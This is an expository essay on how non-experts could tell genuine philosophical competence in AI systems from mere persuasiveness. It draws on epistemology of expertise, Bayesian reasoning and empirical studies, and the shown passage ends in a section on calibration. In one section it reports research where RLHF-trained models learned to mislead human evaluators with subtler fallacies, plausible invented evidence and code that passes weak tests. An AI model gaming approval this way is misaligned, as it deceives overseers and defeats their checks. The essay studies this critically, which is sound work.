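# How non-experts could recognize philosophical competence in AI systems

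## Why is it hard to recognize philosophical competence without having it?

Anyone can now ask an AI model a philosophical question and get a fluent, organized answer, but most people who ask cannot judge whether the answer is good. Philosophers have long studied the general problem of how someone without expertise can tell who has it, known as the novice/expert problem. The problem is harder with AI systems because some of the cues people use to judge one another's expertise do not indicate expertise in an AI.

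An official might have to approve the values that developers will build into an AI system for advising hospitals. The work has stalled over whether the system should give the interests of people not yet born the same weight as those of living patients. She asks a leading AI model, which returns six pages rejecting both options and recommending a third. She can follow every sentence, but she cannot tell whether a step on page four is a sound inference or a well-known mistake. She will not find out later either, because nothing that happens in the hospitals will prove that the system gave people not yet born their proper weight.

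The official is asking a *conceptual question*, one that has no accessible correct answer and no agreed method for settling it, but on which people can still make progress by arguing. *Philosophical competence* is the ability to construct, criticize and weigh arguments on such questions well. It doesn't require holding a particular view, since two competent philosophers can disagree about nearly everything in ethics. The official is a *non-expert*, a person who cannot judge the quality of a philosophical argument directly, so she needs a *signal*, a performance she can observe and score that indicates competence. The danger is a *persuader*, a system that is good at winning agreement or approval but lacks the competence it appears to have. If a persuader would do as well on her test as a competent system, the test is useless to her.

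### The doctor and the quack

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether anyone can distinguish a real doctor from a pretender. To find out whether the doctor knows medicine, an examiner would have to question him about health and disease, which requires knowing medicine. General good sense about what knowledge is would not be enough. Socrates concludes that a person can recognize only a fellow practitioner of his own art.

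Goldman's *Experts* (2001) is less pessimistic. His novice must choose between two self-declared experts who contradict each other, has no opinion on the subject that he would trust, and cannot become an expert before choosing. Goldman defines an expert as someone who has far more true beliefs about a field's main questions than most people, and the skill to find true answers to new ones. He also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert merely knows the existing arguments and who holds which position. A model trained on much of the philosophical literature may be an expert in this weaker sense and report every position on a question correctly, but that doesn't show whether it can weigh them.

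Goldman lists five sources of evidence that a novice can use to judge experts: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. All five are weaker evidence when the subject is philosophy and the supposed expert is an AI system, though some are weakened much more than others.

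Novices struggle to judge an expert's arguments because these rest heavily on what Goldman calls *esoteric* statements, whose truth a novice cannot establish, rather than *exoteric* ones, whose truth he can. In physics, the novice often cannot even understand the premise. In philosophy he usually can, which is riskier, because he can understand "nobody can harm a person who never exists" and still be unable to establish whether it is true or what follows from it. Goldman therefore suggests judging the arguments indirectly. If one debater rebuts every point her opponent makes, and he never rebuts hers, the best explanation may be that she knows more. Quick, smooth replies might add a little evidence, but he warns that practised debaters and coached witnesses give them too. An AI model can reply to any objection within seconds, whether or not the reply is any good. Its speed and polish are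 therefore not evidence of competence, and having *some* answer to every point is much weaker evidence than it would be in a debate between people.

Agreement looks sturdier until one asks how the experts came to agree. Goldman works through this with Bayes' rule. Let H be a claim, and let X(H) and Y(H) stand for the beliefs of two experts, X and Y, that H is true. How far X's belief should move a listener depends on a likelihood ratio: the probability that X would believe H if it is true, divided by the probability that X would believe it if it is false. When both experts believe H, the ratio is

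$$\frac{P(X(H)\mid H)}{P(X(H)\mid \neg H)}\times\frac{P(Y(H)\mid X(H)\ \&\ H)}{P(Y(H)\mid X(H)\ \&\ \neg H)}$$

The second factor measures what Y's agreement adds to X's belief as evidence. If Y believes whatever X believes, the factor equals 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. The same is true if Y goes along with X 80% of the time, whether H is true or false. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y would have been less likely to go along with X when X was wrong.

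Suppose, for illustration, that an AI model endorses claims of some kind 60% of the time when they are true and 30% of the time when they are false. Its endorsement then doubles the odds that such a claim is true. If a thousand copies repeat its verdict, the odds are still only doubled. Models from different companies are not copies, but developers train them on overlapping text, and Goldman names this sort of shared influence as a common reason why experts in one field are not independent. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, rejects the general principle behind Goldman's case against counting heads and holds that Goldman's formal argument for it needs an illegitimate assumption. That objection doesn't affect the formula above, which follows from probability theory and leaves the size of the second factor open. But it is hard to justify setting that factor far above 1 for models trained on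 much the same text. Human philosophers are less alike, but they disagree on the big questions, and Goldman thinks a novice often has no good justification for siding with a mere majority.

A credential is only as reliable as the experts who issue it. Nguyen (2018), in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, observes that planes rarely fall down, which gives an outsider reason to trust aeronautical engineering as a whole and therefore the licences it issues. Philosophy has doctorates and peer review, but no comparable results that an outsider can check. An AI model doesn't have a doctorate. It might well pass the examination for one, but examiners designed it for people, who cannot absorb the whole literature beforehand, so a pass may not mean the same thing for a model that can.

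Evidence about interests is more useful. Goldman cites research finding that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The official can similarly ask who built the model and what they gain from her reliance on it. Usually the builder is a company that does better when users like what they read. That is a reason for caution, but it hardly helps her choose between models, since nearly all of them come from companies with the same interest. Goldman also thinks novices have the most trouble detecting a bias that a whole field shares.

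That leaves track records, which Goldman thinks may be the best source. He uses the example of an eclipse to explain how a novice could check one. In 2000, only a specialist could work out whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and see. If someone keeps getting such questions right, especially when there are countless possible wrong answers, a novice can infer that the person must have special knowledge without acquiring that knowledge themselves.

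Time seldom settles philosophical questions in this way. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith (2026) argues that philosophy is even harder to check than other hard-to-check work, such as long-range forecasting. Nobody can yet grade a forecast about the distant future, but people can grade the same forecaster's short-range predictions, or old ones whose date has passed. Philosophy, and especially ethics, provides no such feedback. Even when philosophers reach a consensus, it may be wrong. AI models do have long records in mathematics and programming, but the official does not know whether success there is evidence that a model is right about the unborn patients.

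### Islands without a bridge

Nguyen calls a field *obvious* if an ordinary adult can see whether its practitioners succeed. A mechanic's customer, for example, can check whether the car starts. In a *subtle* field, only experts can see whether practitioners succeed. Particle physics is subtle, but outsiders can judge it indirectly, because nuclear engineers depend on it and anybody can tell whether a reactor works. Nguyen calls a subtle field without such links a *cognitive island*, where only experts can identify other experts. His leading candidates are morality and aesthetics, and he adds philosophy with a "perhaps".

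The "perhaps" seems right. Carlsmith points out that philosophy draws on abilities from fields that do have tests, such as logic, mathematics and forecasting. A system that is very bad at logic will probably do philosophy badly, so the official can rule out some candidates. But passing these tests doesn't show that a system is good at philosophy as a whole, and a mistake about personal identity doesn't cause a visible failure the way a mistake in reactor design can. Much of philosophy is probably what Nguyen calls a *cognitive swamp*, a near-island where tests and links exist but are difficult and obscure.

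Michael Cholbi argued in 2007 that the isolation makes moral experts' advice useless. Nguyen reconstructs his argument, the *credentials problem*, as follows. A moral expert is someone who reliably gives correct moral advice, but recognizing that the advice is correct takes moral expertise. Examining the adviser's reasons does not help, because telling good moral reasons from bad ones takes the same expertise. So only moral experts can identify a moral expert, and they do not need the advice.

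Nguyen thinks the argument fails because it treats expertise as all or nothing. In his view, most people are partial experts in morality, who have some judgment but also need some help. He gives the example of an academic adviser who keeps challenging his considered views with new arguments. On reflection, he usually finds the adviser's arguments better than his own and changes his mind. He uses his own judgment to assess them, and the results give him grounds for thinking that the adviser's judgment is better. Similarly, the official has a moral sense of her own. If a model keeps raising considerations that she had missed but accepts as important once she sees them, that is some evidence of its competence.

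This evidence has a serious weakness, however, because a persuader would fit the description of the adviser perfectly. It too would change her mind with new arguments that she found better than her own. Nguyen sees the same danger with human advisers and calls the result a *runaway echo chamber*: someone with flawed judgment uses it to choose advisers, who then make it worse. This can happen without laziness or malice. In aviation or medicine, a crashed plane or a dead patient interrupts the process, but there is no such check on a cognitive island.

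The official also has to justify the choice of adviser to others. Sarah McGrath observes that there is no equivalent of an eye examination for moral vision. Nguyen draws on this to conclude that, on a true island, there can be no credential that all sides accept as long as they disagree in substance. Opponents with a different moral outlook will rank the advisers differently. Even if the official could recognize a competent model, "I found its arguments better than mine" would not satisfy a legislature. On Nguyen's account, a signal therefore has to connect philosophy to something that outsiders can score, and people who disagree about the philosophy have to be able to agree on the score.

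### Do people recognize better philosophy than they can produce?

How serious this problem is depends on whether people can recognize better philosophy than they can write, which is disputed. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for the research organization Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) claims that in general they can. It is easier to see that Derek Parfit, the British moral philosopher, was doing very good work than to do work at his level. Many activities are like this, and Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would be surprising if the pattern stopped abruptly in philosophy.

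The essay builds an "escalating ladder" on this claim. Human philosophers grade AI models on their reasoning, ignoring as far as possible whether they agree with the conclusions, and developers adjust the models to score higher. If the graders can assess work somewhat above their own level, this produces a model somewhat better than most of them. That model grades the next generation, which grades the one after. Carlsmith relies on the same gap between generating and evaluating when he proposes having the best human judges assess philosophical reasoning they could not have produced themselves.

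Wei Dai takes the opposite view in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*. Forethought introduces Dai as a computer engineer known for work in cryptography and for contributions to decision theory and AI safety. In early 2024, image generators were still drawing hands with four or six fingers. Dai expected developers to solve that problem because people can easily see when a hand is wrong, so giving feedback is quick and takes little effort. He argues that philosophy shares the features that made hands difficult, such as scarce good examples in the training data, but lacks the ones that made them fixable. Nobody can quickly produce more good examples, nobody has an explicit account of the principles involved, and it is not easy to recognize how well a system is doing.

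Dai has also argued that people, including professionals, do a lot of bad philosophy and often cannot recognize good philosophy. His example is Newcomb's problem. A player can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box that holds a thousand dollars. A highly reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it foresaw that the player would take that box alone. Many professional philosophers would take both, reasoning that the money is already there or it isn't. Dai thinks this is a mistake, since the players who take only the closed box are the ones who get rich. A defender of taking both can fairly object that Dai has assumed the answer. But whoever is right, able people have studied both arguments for decades, and many of them have failed to recognize the better one.

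The two sides disagree partly because they mean different things by recognition. Bentham's Bulldog means seeing that a piece of reasoning is skilful, as when a philosopher who would take one box admires an excellent paper arguing for two. Dai's example is about seeing which conclusion is correct. The essay concedes that skilled philosophers might not reach the same conclusion. Perhaps the ideal Kantian, who puts duty first, is neither a better nor a worse philosopher than the ideal utilitarian, who counts only welfare, in which case greater skill would never lead them to agree. Recognizing skill is enough for a signal of philosophical competence, since competence does not require any particular conclusion. But it would not be enough for the official if she wanted the truth about the unborn.

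Even philosophical skill may be harder to recognize than the Parfit example suggests. Readers today already know Parfit's reputation, so part of what feels like recognizing his skill is relying on the testimony of other philosophers. Recognition also seems to depend on training. A commenter on Dai's post pointed out that an analytic philosopher would call work in the style of Jacques Derrida bad philosophy, and that a committed phenomenologist would say nearly the same about analytic work. Dai agreed that this was a hard part of the problem. His partial plan is to first work out what each school is doing. He guesses that if nobody manages that in time, AI developers will fall back on their own taste.

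Another problem with the ladder is that errors can accumulate over many steps. Suppose, again only for illustration, that each generation of graders has a 95% chance of picking the better reasoner over one that merely looks better. The chance that ten steps in a row all go right is then about 60%. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which is probably false, because every generation learns from graders with the same blind spots and a persuader would target those blind spots. Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several lines of models and trusting them where they converge. But Goldman's second factor applies here too, because lines that all descend from the same human graders and the same library can converge for reasons unrelated to truth.

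On balance, trained philosophers can plausibly recognize work slightly better than they could produce, which is the case Bentham's Bulldog describes. The official lacks that training. She would have to trust philosophers to identify those slightly better than themselves, then trust that group to do the same, and so on, which returns her to relying on credentials. If philosophers can recognize better work than they can produce, a signal of competence may use expert impressions of quality, provided that the work is not too far beyond the experts' own ability. If Dai is right, a signal must not depend on anyone's impression of how good the philosophy seems. He particularly fears a model that appears to improve at philosophy faster than it really does, because people would begin to trust it and it could be hard to talk them out of it.

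### Philosophy that may have no right answer

Goldman's definition of an expert assumes that the expert's questions have true answers. Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes here for himself, is unsure whether this holds for some of philosophy, especially ethics. He describes much of philosophy as extending familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. People have a working grasp of "knowledge", "honesty" or "wrong" from ordinary life. When an odd case turns up, they go back and forth between their intuitions about it and their general principles, revising either until the two fit. For example, existing moral practice might extend in several ways to the question of whether scientists may use pigs in medical experiments, with no fact that makes one of them correct. People could still care a great deal about extending it in a particular way because that way is their own.

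For this reason Carlsmith speaks of "human-like philosophy", meaning the kind that humans would endorse on reflection, rather than simply good or correct philosophy. He leaves open that it may also be correct in some absolute sense. If it isn't, teaching an AI system philosophy is more like raising it in a culture than teaching it physics. He expects that advanced systems will eventually be able to do such philosophy, and worries more about whether they will actually do it.

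The right signal of philosophical competence depends on whether there is a truth to find. If there is, the signal should track how reliably a system finds it, and agreement between independently built systems is good evidence of that. Otherwise, the signal should track how closely a system's reasoning matches what people would accept on reflection. Agreement between systems is weak evidence of this, since they might converge on a way of reasoning that people would reject after thinking it over. Someone also has to say which people the reasoning should match. Carlsmith admits that different humans might reach different conclusions on reflection, and he compares the question "whose version of philosophy?" to the older question of whom an AI system should be aligned to.

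The official also cannot measure reflective endorsement by asking people whether they agree. Carlsmith describes an AI system that can foresee how its users' answer to a question will change with the framing, so the answer they give depends on which framing the system chooses. Persuaders are also good at getting people's present approval, so on this view a signal has to distinguish what people approve of now from what they would endorse later.

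The two accounts set the same standard for much of everyday philosophical work. On both, a system fails if it misses a hidden premise or lets a word change its meaning halfway through an argument. But they set different standards for the official's question. If there is a true answer about how much the unborn should count, she wants the system most likely to find it, even if its reasoning seems foreign to thoughtful people. If there is no true answer, reasoning that would still seem foreign to them after long reflection is itself a fault.

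## Why is a convincing performance weak evidence of competence?

The six pages impressed the official, which is some evidence that the system is competent, since a system that knew no philosophy would probably have written something worse. How strong this evidence is depends on how often competent systems impress people like her, and how often merely persuasive ones do. She can't learn these rates by rereading the pages.

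### The rule for weighing a signal

Bayes' rule, which Goldman used to weigh what experts believe, also turns this comparison into a number. Let C mean that a system is competent, and let "pass" mean that it passes some test. Then

$$\frac{P(C\mid \text{pass})}{P(\neg C\mid \text{pass})}=\frac{P(C)}{P(\neg C)}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid C)}{P(\text{pass}\mid \neg C)}$$

The left side is the *posterior odds*, the odds that the system is competent once it has passed the test. They equal the *prior odds* (the odds before the test) times the *likelihood ratio*. The likelihood ratio here is the chance that a competent system passes divided by the chance that an incompetent one does.

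Suppose the official thinks a system has a 20% chance of being competent, or odds of 1 to 4, and every incompetent system on offer is a persuader. (All figures here are invented.) Her test is to read an essay by the system and see whether it convinces her. If 90% of competent systems and 80% of persuaders pass, the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.80, or 1.125. A pass raises the odds from 0.25 to about 0.28, and the probability from 20% to about 22%. If she instead uses a harder test, which 90% of competent systems but only 15% of persuaders pass, the ratio is 6, and a pass raises the odds to 1.5 and the probability to 60%.

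Counting systems gives the same result. If 200 of a thousand systems are competent, the essay test passes 180 of them and 640 persuaders, so a system that passes is still most likely a persuader. The harder test passes the same 180 competent systems but only 120 persuaders.

Competent systems do equally well on both tests, so the whole difference in results comes from the persuaders. We learn little about a proposed test's value from knowing whether a good system would pass it. Someone also has to find out how a bad system does on it.

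Failure can be more informative than success. If a system fails the essay test, its odds of being competent halve, because persuaders fail twice as often as competent systems (20% versus 10%). The official can therefore use essays to rule out some candidates, but not to choose one.

The likelihood ratio also depends on which incompetent authors are around. For most of history, few untrained people could write six orderly pages about duties to the unborn, so someone who did had probably studied the subject, and good prose was decent evidence of competence. AI models write orderly prose about anything, so many more incompetent authors now pass as competent, and the ratio has dropped.

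### What do impressions respond to?

In a well-known experiment reported in 1973, Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor to lecture as "Dr. Myron L. Fox" on the use of game theory in training physicians. He had invented qualifications, a warm manner and a script full of contradictions and double talk. Small audiences of educators and mental-health professionals gave him mostly favourable ratings. No real expert gave the lecture for comparison, so the experiment doesn't yield a likelihood ratio. But it suggests that the ratio's denominator, the chance that someone without competence passes, can be high even when the listeners are educated.

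Competent people may also fail to convince a judge who knows less than they do. The psychologists David Dunning and Jeremy Cone argued that people have particular trouble recognizing knowledge superior to their own. One reason is that people judge others' answers by their own. If a judge unknowingly gets four of ten questions wrong and marks other people against his answers, someone who gets all ten right will score six, while a flatterer who repeats the judge's answers will score ten. For this judge the likelihood ratio is below 1, which means that a convincing performance is evidence against competence. Real judges are less rigid, since a good argument sometimes shows them that they were wrong. But they have to recognize the argument as good, and they may be unable to do that on the questions they got wrong.

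Moral advice is closer to the official's problem. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), a representative sample of 299 American adults rated ten pairs of moral evaluations of wrongdoing, written by people and by GPT-4, a leading model of the time, without knowing which were which. According to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, they tended to rate the AI passages as more virtuous, intelligent, trustworthy and rational.

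A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, points out that the human passages came from university undergraduates and attributes the preference to style. Beating undergraduates is a low bar. In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues set a higher one by comparing advice from GPT-4o, a later model, with advice from *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. American participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

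GPT-4o may have given advice as good as Appiah's, or it may have given worse advice in a tone that readers liked. We can't tell which from the ratings alone, because there is no answer key to compare them with. If the advice was worse, readers' approval has a likelihood ratio of about 1 or lower, since the better adviser wins approval no more often than the worse one. If the advice was as good, approval might still be a poor test that happened to get this case right.

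Even people trained in philosophy can disagree sharply about a performance, depending on whether they respond to the conversation as a whole or check its details. The philosopher Rebecca Lowe wrote in late 2024 that talking to OpenAI's o1 model was like talking to someone who had seriously studied philosophy, and that it could easily earn a doctorate in the subject, though it still made mistakes. Several readers tested the claim in the comments on *Gpt could easily get a PhD on any philosophical topic*, a post about her view on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. One asked a free version of ChatGPT to explain the four-category ontology, a theory about the basic kinds of things that exist, developed by Rebecca Lowe's father, E. J. Lowe. It got the theory wrong twice and corrected itself only after the reader supplied the right answer. Another reader posted a better attempt from the paid version.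 The first reader agreed that it was better, but still found basic mistakes and objections based on misreadings, and judged it middling undergraduate work.

These models are now nearly two years old, and newer ones would probably do better on that question. But the sceptic used prior knowledge of the theory to find the errors, and the official would have had only the conversation.

### What happens when approval becomes the target?

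Because philosophy has no answer key, the best measurements of misleading performance come from other subjects. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two tasks with known answers: two-option questions about long passages, and programming problems. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a standard way of training AI models. People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that the second predicts will get high ratings.

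The researchers compared models before and after this training. For the reading task, they recruited 35 people through a freelancing site, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students, and gave them three minutes per question. For the programming task, they recruited ten students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per question and could write and run their own tests. The evaluators judged outputs for 250 questions in each task without knowing which version of the model had produced them. They earned more when they judged correctly.

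Training barely improved the models' answers, but it made evaluators approve them more often. The table gives the results for three training setups, two for reading and one for programming. The last column covers only questions that both versions of a model got wrong.

| What the training rewarded | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
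|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: predicted ratings of argued answers | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading: predicted preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming: passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

In the first setup, evaluators who read the trained model's arguments chose the wrong one of two options more than half the time, which is worse than random guessing.

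These figures also put a rough ceiling on the likelihood ratio of approval, which is how many times more likely evaluators were to approve a correct answer than a wrong one. If evaluators in the first setup had approved every correct answer, the ratio would have been about 2.4 before training and 1/0.651, or about 1.5, afterwards. For an answer with a 20% chance of being right, approval could therefore have raised that chance to at most 38% before training and 28% afterwards. The ceiling is rough because questions that both versions missed may be unusually deceptive.

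The trained models misled people in ways the official would find hard to catch. Before training, a model defending a wrong answer often contradicted itself or offered irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, its invented evidence was more plausible and its fallacies were subtler. Some of its faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote, though evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on those written before training (558 seconds against 540). When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for actual correctness, it improved at the task and misled people far less often when it was wrong. So the problem seems to come from rewarding a flawed stand-in for correctness, rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

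The models were small by today's standards, the time limits were short, and neither task involved philosophy. Evaluators with an afternoon might well have caught more errors. But the problem would be harder to detect in philosophy. The researchers could see that approval and correctness had diverged because they had the correct answers. A company that trained a model on people's ratings of its philosophical essays would see the ratings go up, but would have no correct answers to check them against.

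This is why a signal can lose its value after people start to rely on it. If the official's ministry announces that it will license whichever model impresses its reviewers most, developers will have a reason to train their models to impress them, and the share of incompetent systems that pass will rise. This can happen without any developer intending to deceive, just as nobody in the experiment told the models to mislead.

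### Can an expert arguer be beaten on volume?

Short encounters with small models may understate what persuasion requires. It might seem that a system would have to reason very well to persuade people better than a world-class debater does. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested leading models against world-class debaters in four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners.

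In the experiments on opinions, British participants rated their agreement with one of ten policy positions on a scale of 0 to 100, discussed the position by text with a person or an AI model, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or a model. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the positions, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and competed for bonuses.

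Random members of the public shifted opinion by 4.7 points more than the control chat did. The debaters shifted it by 8.3 points more than the control, and the AI models by 4.6 points more than the debaters. Forty-three of the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still shifted opinion by 4.1 points less than the AI did.

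The researchers then limited the AI models to the debaters' message length and pace. The debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54 words per message, while the models had been writing 294 almost instantly. Under these limits, the models did no better than the coached debaters. They lost 4.2 points, more than the 3.6 that separated a random member of the public from an elite debater. The models were as competent as before, but they became much less persuasive because they wrote less and more slowly. Listeners also rated the strength of their arguments about 12 points lower. Part of that drop is fair, since a shorter message has room for fewer arguments, but it means that ratings of argument strength partly measure quantity.

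The number of checkable factual claims seems to have mattered most. It fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and across the human and AI groups it accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up was only 0.05. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling that they had learned a lot.

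The debaters were more persuasive than the public, so among people, persuasiveness may be some evidence of skill at arguing. It is much weaker evidence when one of the candidates can produce three hundred words in under a second. This does not show that the models argued badly. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed them to persuade by providing information, and some were more accurate on average than the humans. But a listener who was persuaded had almost no way of knowing whether she had talked to one of the more accurate models.

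The official might wait to see whether the opinion lasts. If persuasion wears off and good reasons last, an opinion that survives several months would be better evidence of competence. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The delay removed most of both effects, and at least as large a proportion of the humans' as of the AI's, but nothing in the result suggests that waiting favours whoever had the better case.

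### Should it matter who wrote the argument?

If the official can learn so little from reading the text, perhaps they should look at its source instead. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, made a similar argument in July 2026 to explain why he doesn't want AI-written emails about philosophy and why he thinks journals should reject AI-written submissions. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* quotes the argument at length.

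He accepts that a sound argument is sound whoever produces it. But readers have limited time, and even philosophers have limited ability to follow the details outside their own specialism, so they need other evidence of how good an argument is. Expert authorship is evidence of this kind. A view is more likely to deserve attention if a human expert wrote the text than if an AI model wrote exactly the same words. Publication in a respected journal is similar evidence, because several experts have judged the paper worthy.

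Schwitzgebel gives two reasons for treating human and AI authorship differently. He thinks human experts think better than AI models, and that their choice of words reflects sensitivities they may not be aware of. He also thinks an AI draft doesn't earn the same credit when an expert approves it. Reading and agreeing is much more passive than composing, so an expert may let through an approximate word that she would never have chosen. In terms of Bayes' rule, knowing the author changes the reader's prior odds.

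In a reply on the site, Dale E. Miller agrees that human authorship is useful evidence about an unpublished paper he finds on the internet, but thinks that publication in *Ethics*, a leading journal, is such strong evidence that the author hardly matters. A commenter called "Grumpy Logician" responds that published papers vary dramatically in quality, even in top journals, and that the author has usually thought about the topic more deeply than any reviewer. Miller concedes that he would rather read a philosopher he respects, but he isn't sure how much human authorship should count when he is choosing between a paper by a human he knows nothing about and one by an AI.

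That seems right, and it shows that the credit comes mainly from a record the reader already has reason to trust, or from years of training that would have been hard to complete without some ability, rather than from being human.

Another commenter objects to the premise that human experts think better than AI models. This is the more serious difficulty for the official, because she is trying to find out whether a model thinks well. If she assumes that it doesn't, she needs no test. The premise is also about current AI models. Kris Rhodes makes a related point about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. He says everyone would want to read a real solution, but he doesn't think a computer's claim to have one is worth reading yet, though it might be in a few years.

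Kenny Easwaran says someone working at OpenAI told him about using AI to generate roughly a thousand mathematical papers in a few weeks. Several dozen appeared to contain correct proofs of unsolved problems that people cared about, but only about ten were worth reading. If that is typical, a mathematician who knows only that an AI model wrote a paper has good reason not to read it. People can still find the correct proofs by checking them. Patrick Lin doubts that philosophers could sort a similar set of papers, because most philosophical claims have no comparable check.

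Authorship is also easy to fake. Eli Alshanetsky agrees with Schwitzgebel about the value of an expert's own words, but notes that journals have no public way to verify who wrote something. A rule requiring human authors would depend on pledges and editors' hunches. Matthew Braham circulated a test in which people try to identify AI-written hotel reviews, and reports that his colleagues scored between 53% and 66%. One reader scored 75% and pointed out that longer, more expert texts would be a better test. This isn't careful research, but it gives no reason to be confident that editors could enforce the rule.

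A writer on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) argues that it is crucial where philosophical ideas come from because philosophy, like literature, expresses its author's history, outlook and voice as well as being about a subject. If so, an AI model lacks something that no test performance would give it. That may be a good reason to keep reading human philosophers, but it matters less to the official, who wants to know whether a recommendation about hospitals stands up to criticism, whoever made it.

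A narrower form of Schwitzgebel's argument is still useful to the official. People give expert authors a kind of trust without noticing. A commenter called "Meme" describes struggling with a hard passage in AI-generated text and realizing that he had no confidence that it made sense at all. With human authors, he had always assumed that the effort would be worthwhile. The official's doubtful step on page four doesn't deserve that trust unless the model has earned it. Schwitzgebel's argument doesn't rule out a model earning it, but the model would have to do so through performances that an incompetent system couldn't easily have produced.

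### How can a system pass without competence?

A system can charm the judge into passing it whenever the score is somebody's opinion, as in all the experiments above. The remedy is to score the system against something it can't influence by persuasion. This doesn't prevent two other ways of passing without competence, and philosophy is more vulnerable to both than most subjects.

An AI system can perform convincingly without being competent by imitating experts. *Discerning What Matters* (2025), a paper on assessing the moral competence of AI models, draws an analogy with mathematics. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would get many right, but it would also reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that multiplying always makes a number larger, and it wouldn't be any good at mathematics. The paper makes the same criticism of Delphi, an AI system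 that predicts common moral intuitions. Copying professional philosophers would give better answers than copying the public, and a language model trained on Daniel Dennett's work has already produced answers that experts on Dennett had trouble telling from his own. An imitator's answers differ from a competent system's only where the competent answer departs from what experts typically say. In mathematics, a proof can reveal such a case, but on a philosophical question a non-expert can't tell whether a departure from expert opinion is an insight or a blunder.

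An AI system that imitates philosophers can be useful on familiar questions, where it may well give a non-expert the answer a good philosopher would have given. It becomes dangerous on questions philosophers haven't yet considered, because it has nothing to copy but still answers in the same assured style.

A system can also give a convincing answer by recalling it. In the 2024 discussion on Daily Nous, Rob Hughes asked o1 how to measure exactly four litres of water with a four-litre jug, a five-litre jug and a tap. Instead of just filling the four-litre jug, the model filled the five-litre jug and poured from it into the other, which works but wastes a litre. Hughes attributed this to the question's resemblance to a well-known puzzle that uses jugs of three and five litres. If he had asked the well-known puzzle, a remembered solution would have looked just like reasoning. Some readers suspected,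 without offering proof, that developers quietly fix whichever puzzles become famous. Even the suspicion makes a famous puzzle a poor test. Nearly every standard example in philosophy, including the question of whether a person who never exists can be harmed, has decades of published discussion behind it, so the best paragraph in the official's six pages may be a paraphrase of something published in 1984.

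Blocking one of these ways of faking competence often leaves the others open. A system can't charm its way through a multiple-choice exam on the philosophical literature, but it could pass from memory. A live debate on a brand-new question rules out recall but gives a persuasive system ideal conditions. A hard-to-fake signal therefore needs questions for which neither the answer nor any close discussion was available beforehand. It also needs a score that outsiders can apply, as Nguyen's account requires, so that the result doesn't depend on an impressionable judge.

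Imitation is still possible when both of these conditions are met, so the signal must also be harder for an incompetent system to produce than for a competent one. That difficulty has to arise during development, because at the time of the test a model can write another six pages with almost no effort, whether or not it understands them. A good test would make it more work to build a system that fakes the performance than to build one that is competent.

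These conditions are difficult to satisfy together on a conceptual question. A score that anyone can apply normally requires a known answer, which may already be in the training data. If nobody knows the answer, the system can't have memorized it, but nobody can mark its response either. But a test that falls well short of the ideal can still be worth using. If a change to the essay test cut the share of persuaders who pass from 80% to 40%, while competent systems still passed 90% of the time, the ratio of the two pass rates would double to 2.25. A pass would then raise the official's estimate from 20% to 36%.

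## Can calibration be tested on questions nobody can settle?

If an adviser attaches a probability to each of his claims, other people can later score him by counting how many came true, without relying on anyone's impressions. The official could likewise ask the AI model for the probability that people not yet born should count as much as living patients, instead of six pages of argument. If it answered 70%, she would then have to find out whether that was a good answer.

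### Scoring a probability

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the claims turn out true. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims he rates at 70% are true, about 20% of those he rates at 20% are true, and so on. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to true claims than to false ones. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, depends on both:

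$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability given to claim $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A perfect score is 0, and lower is better.

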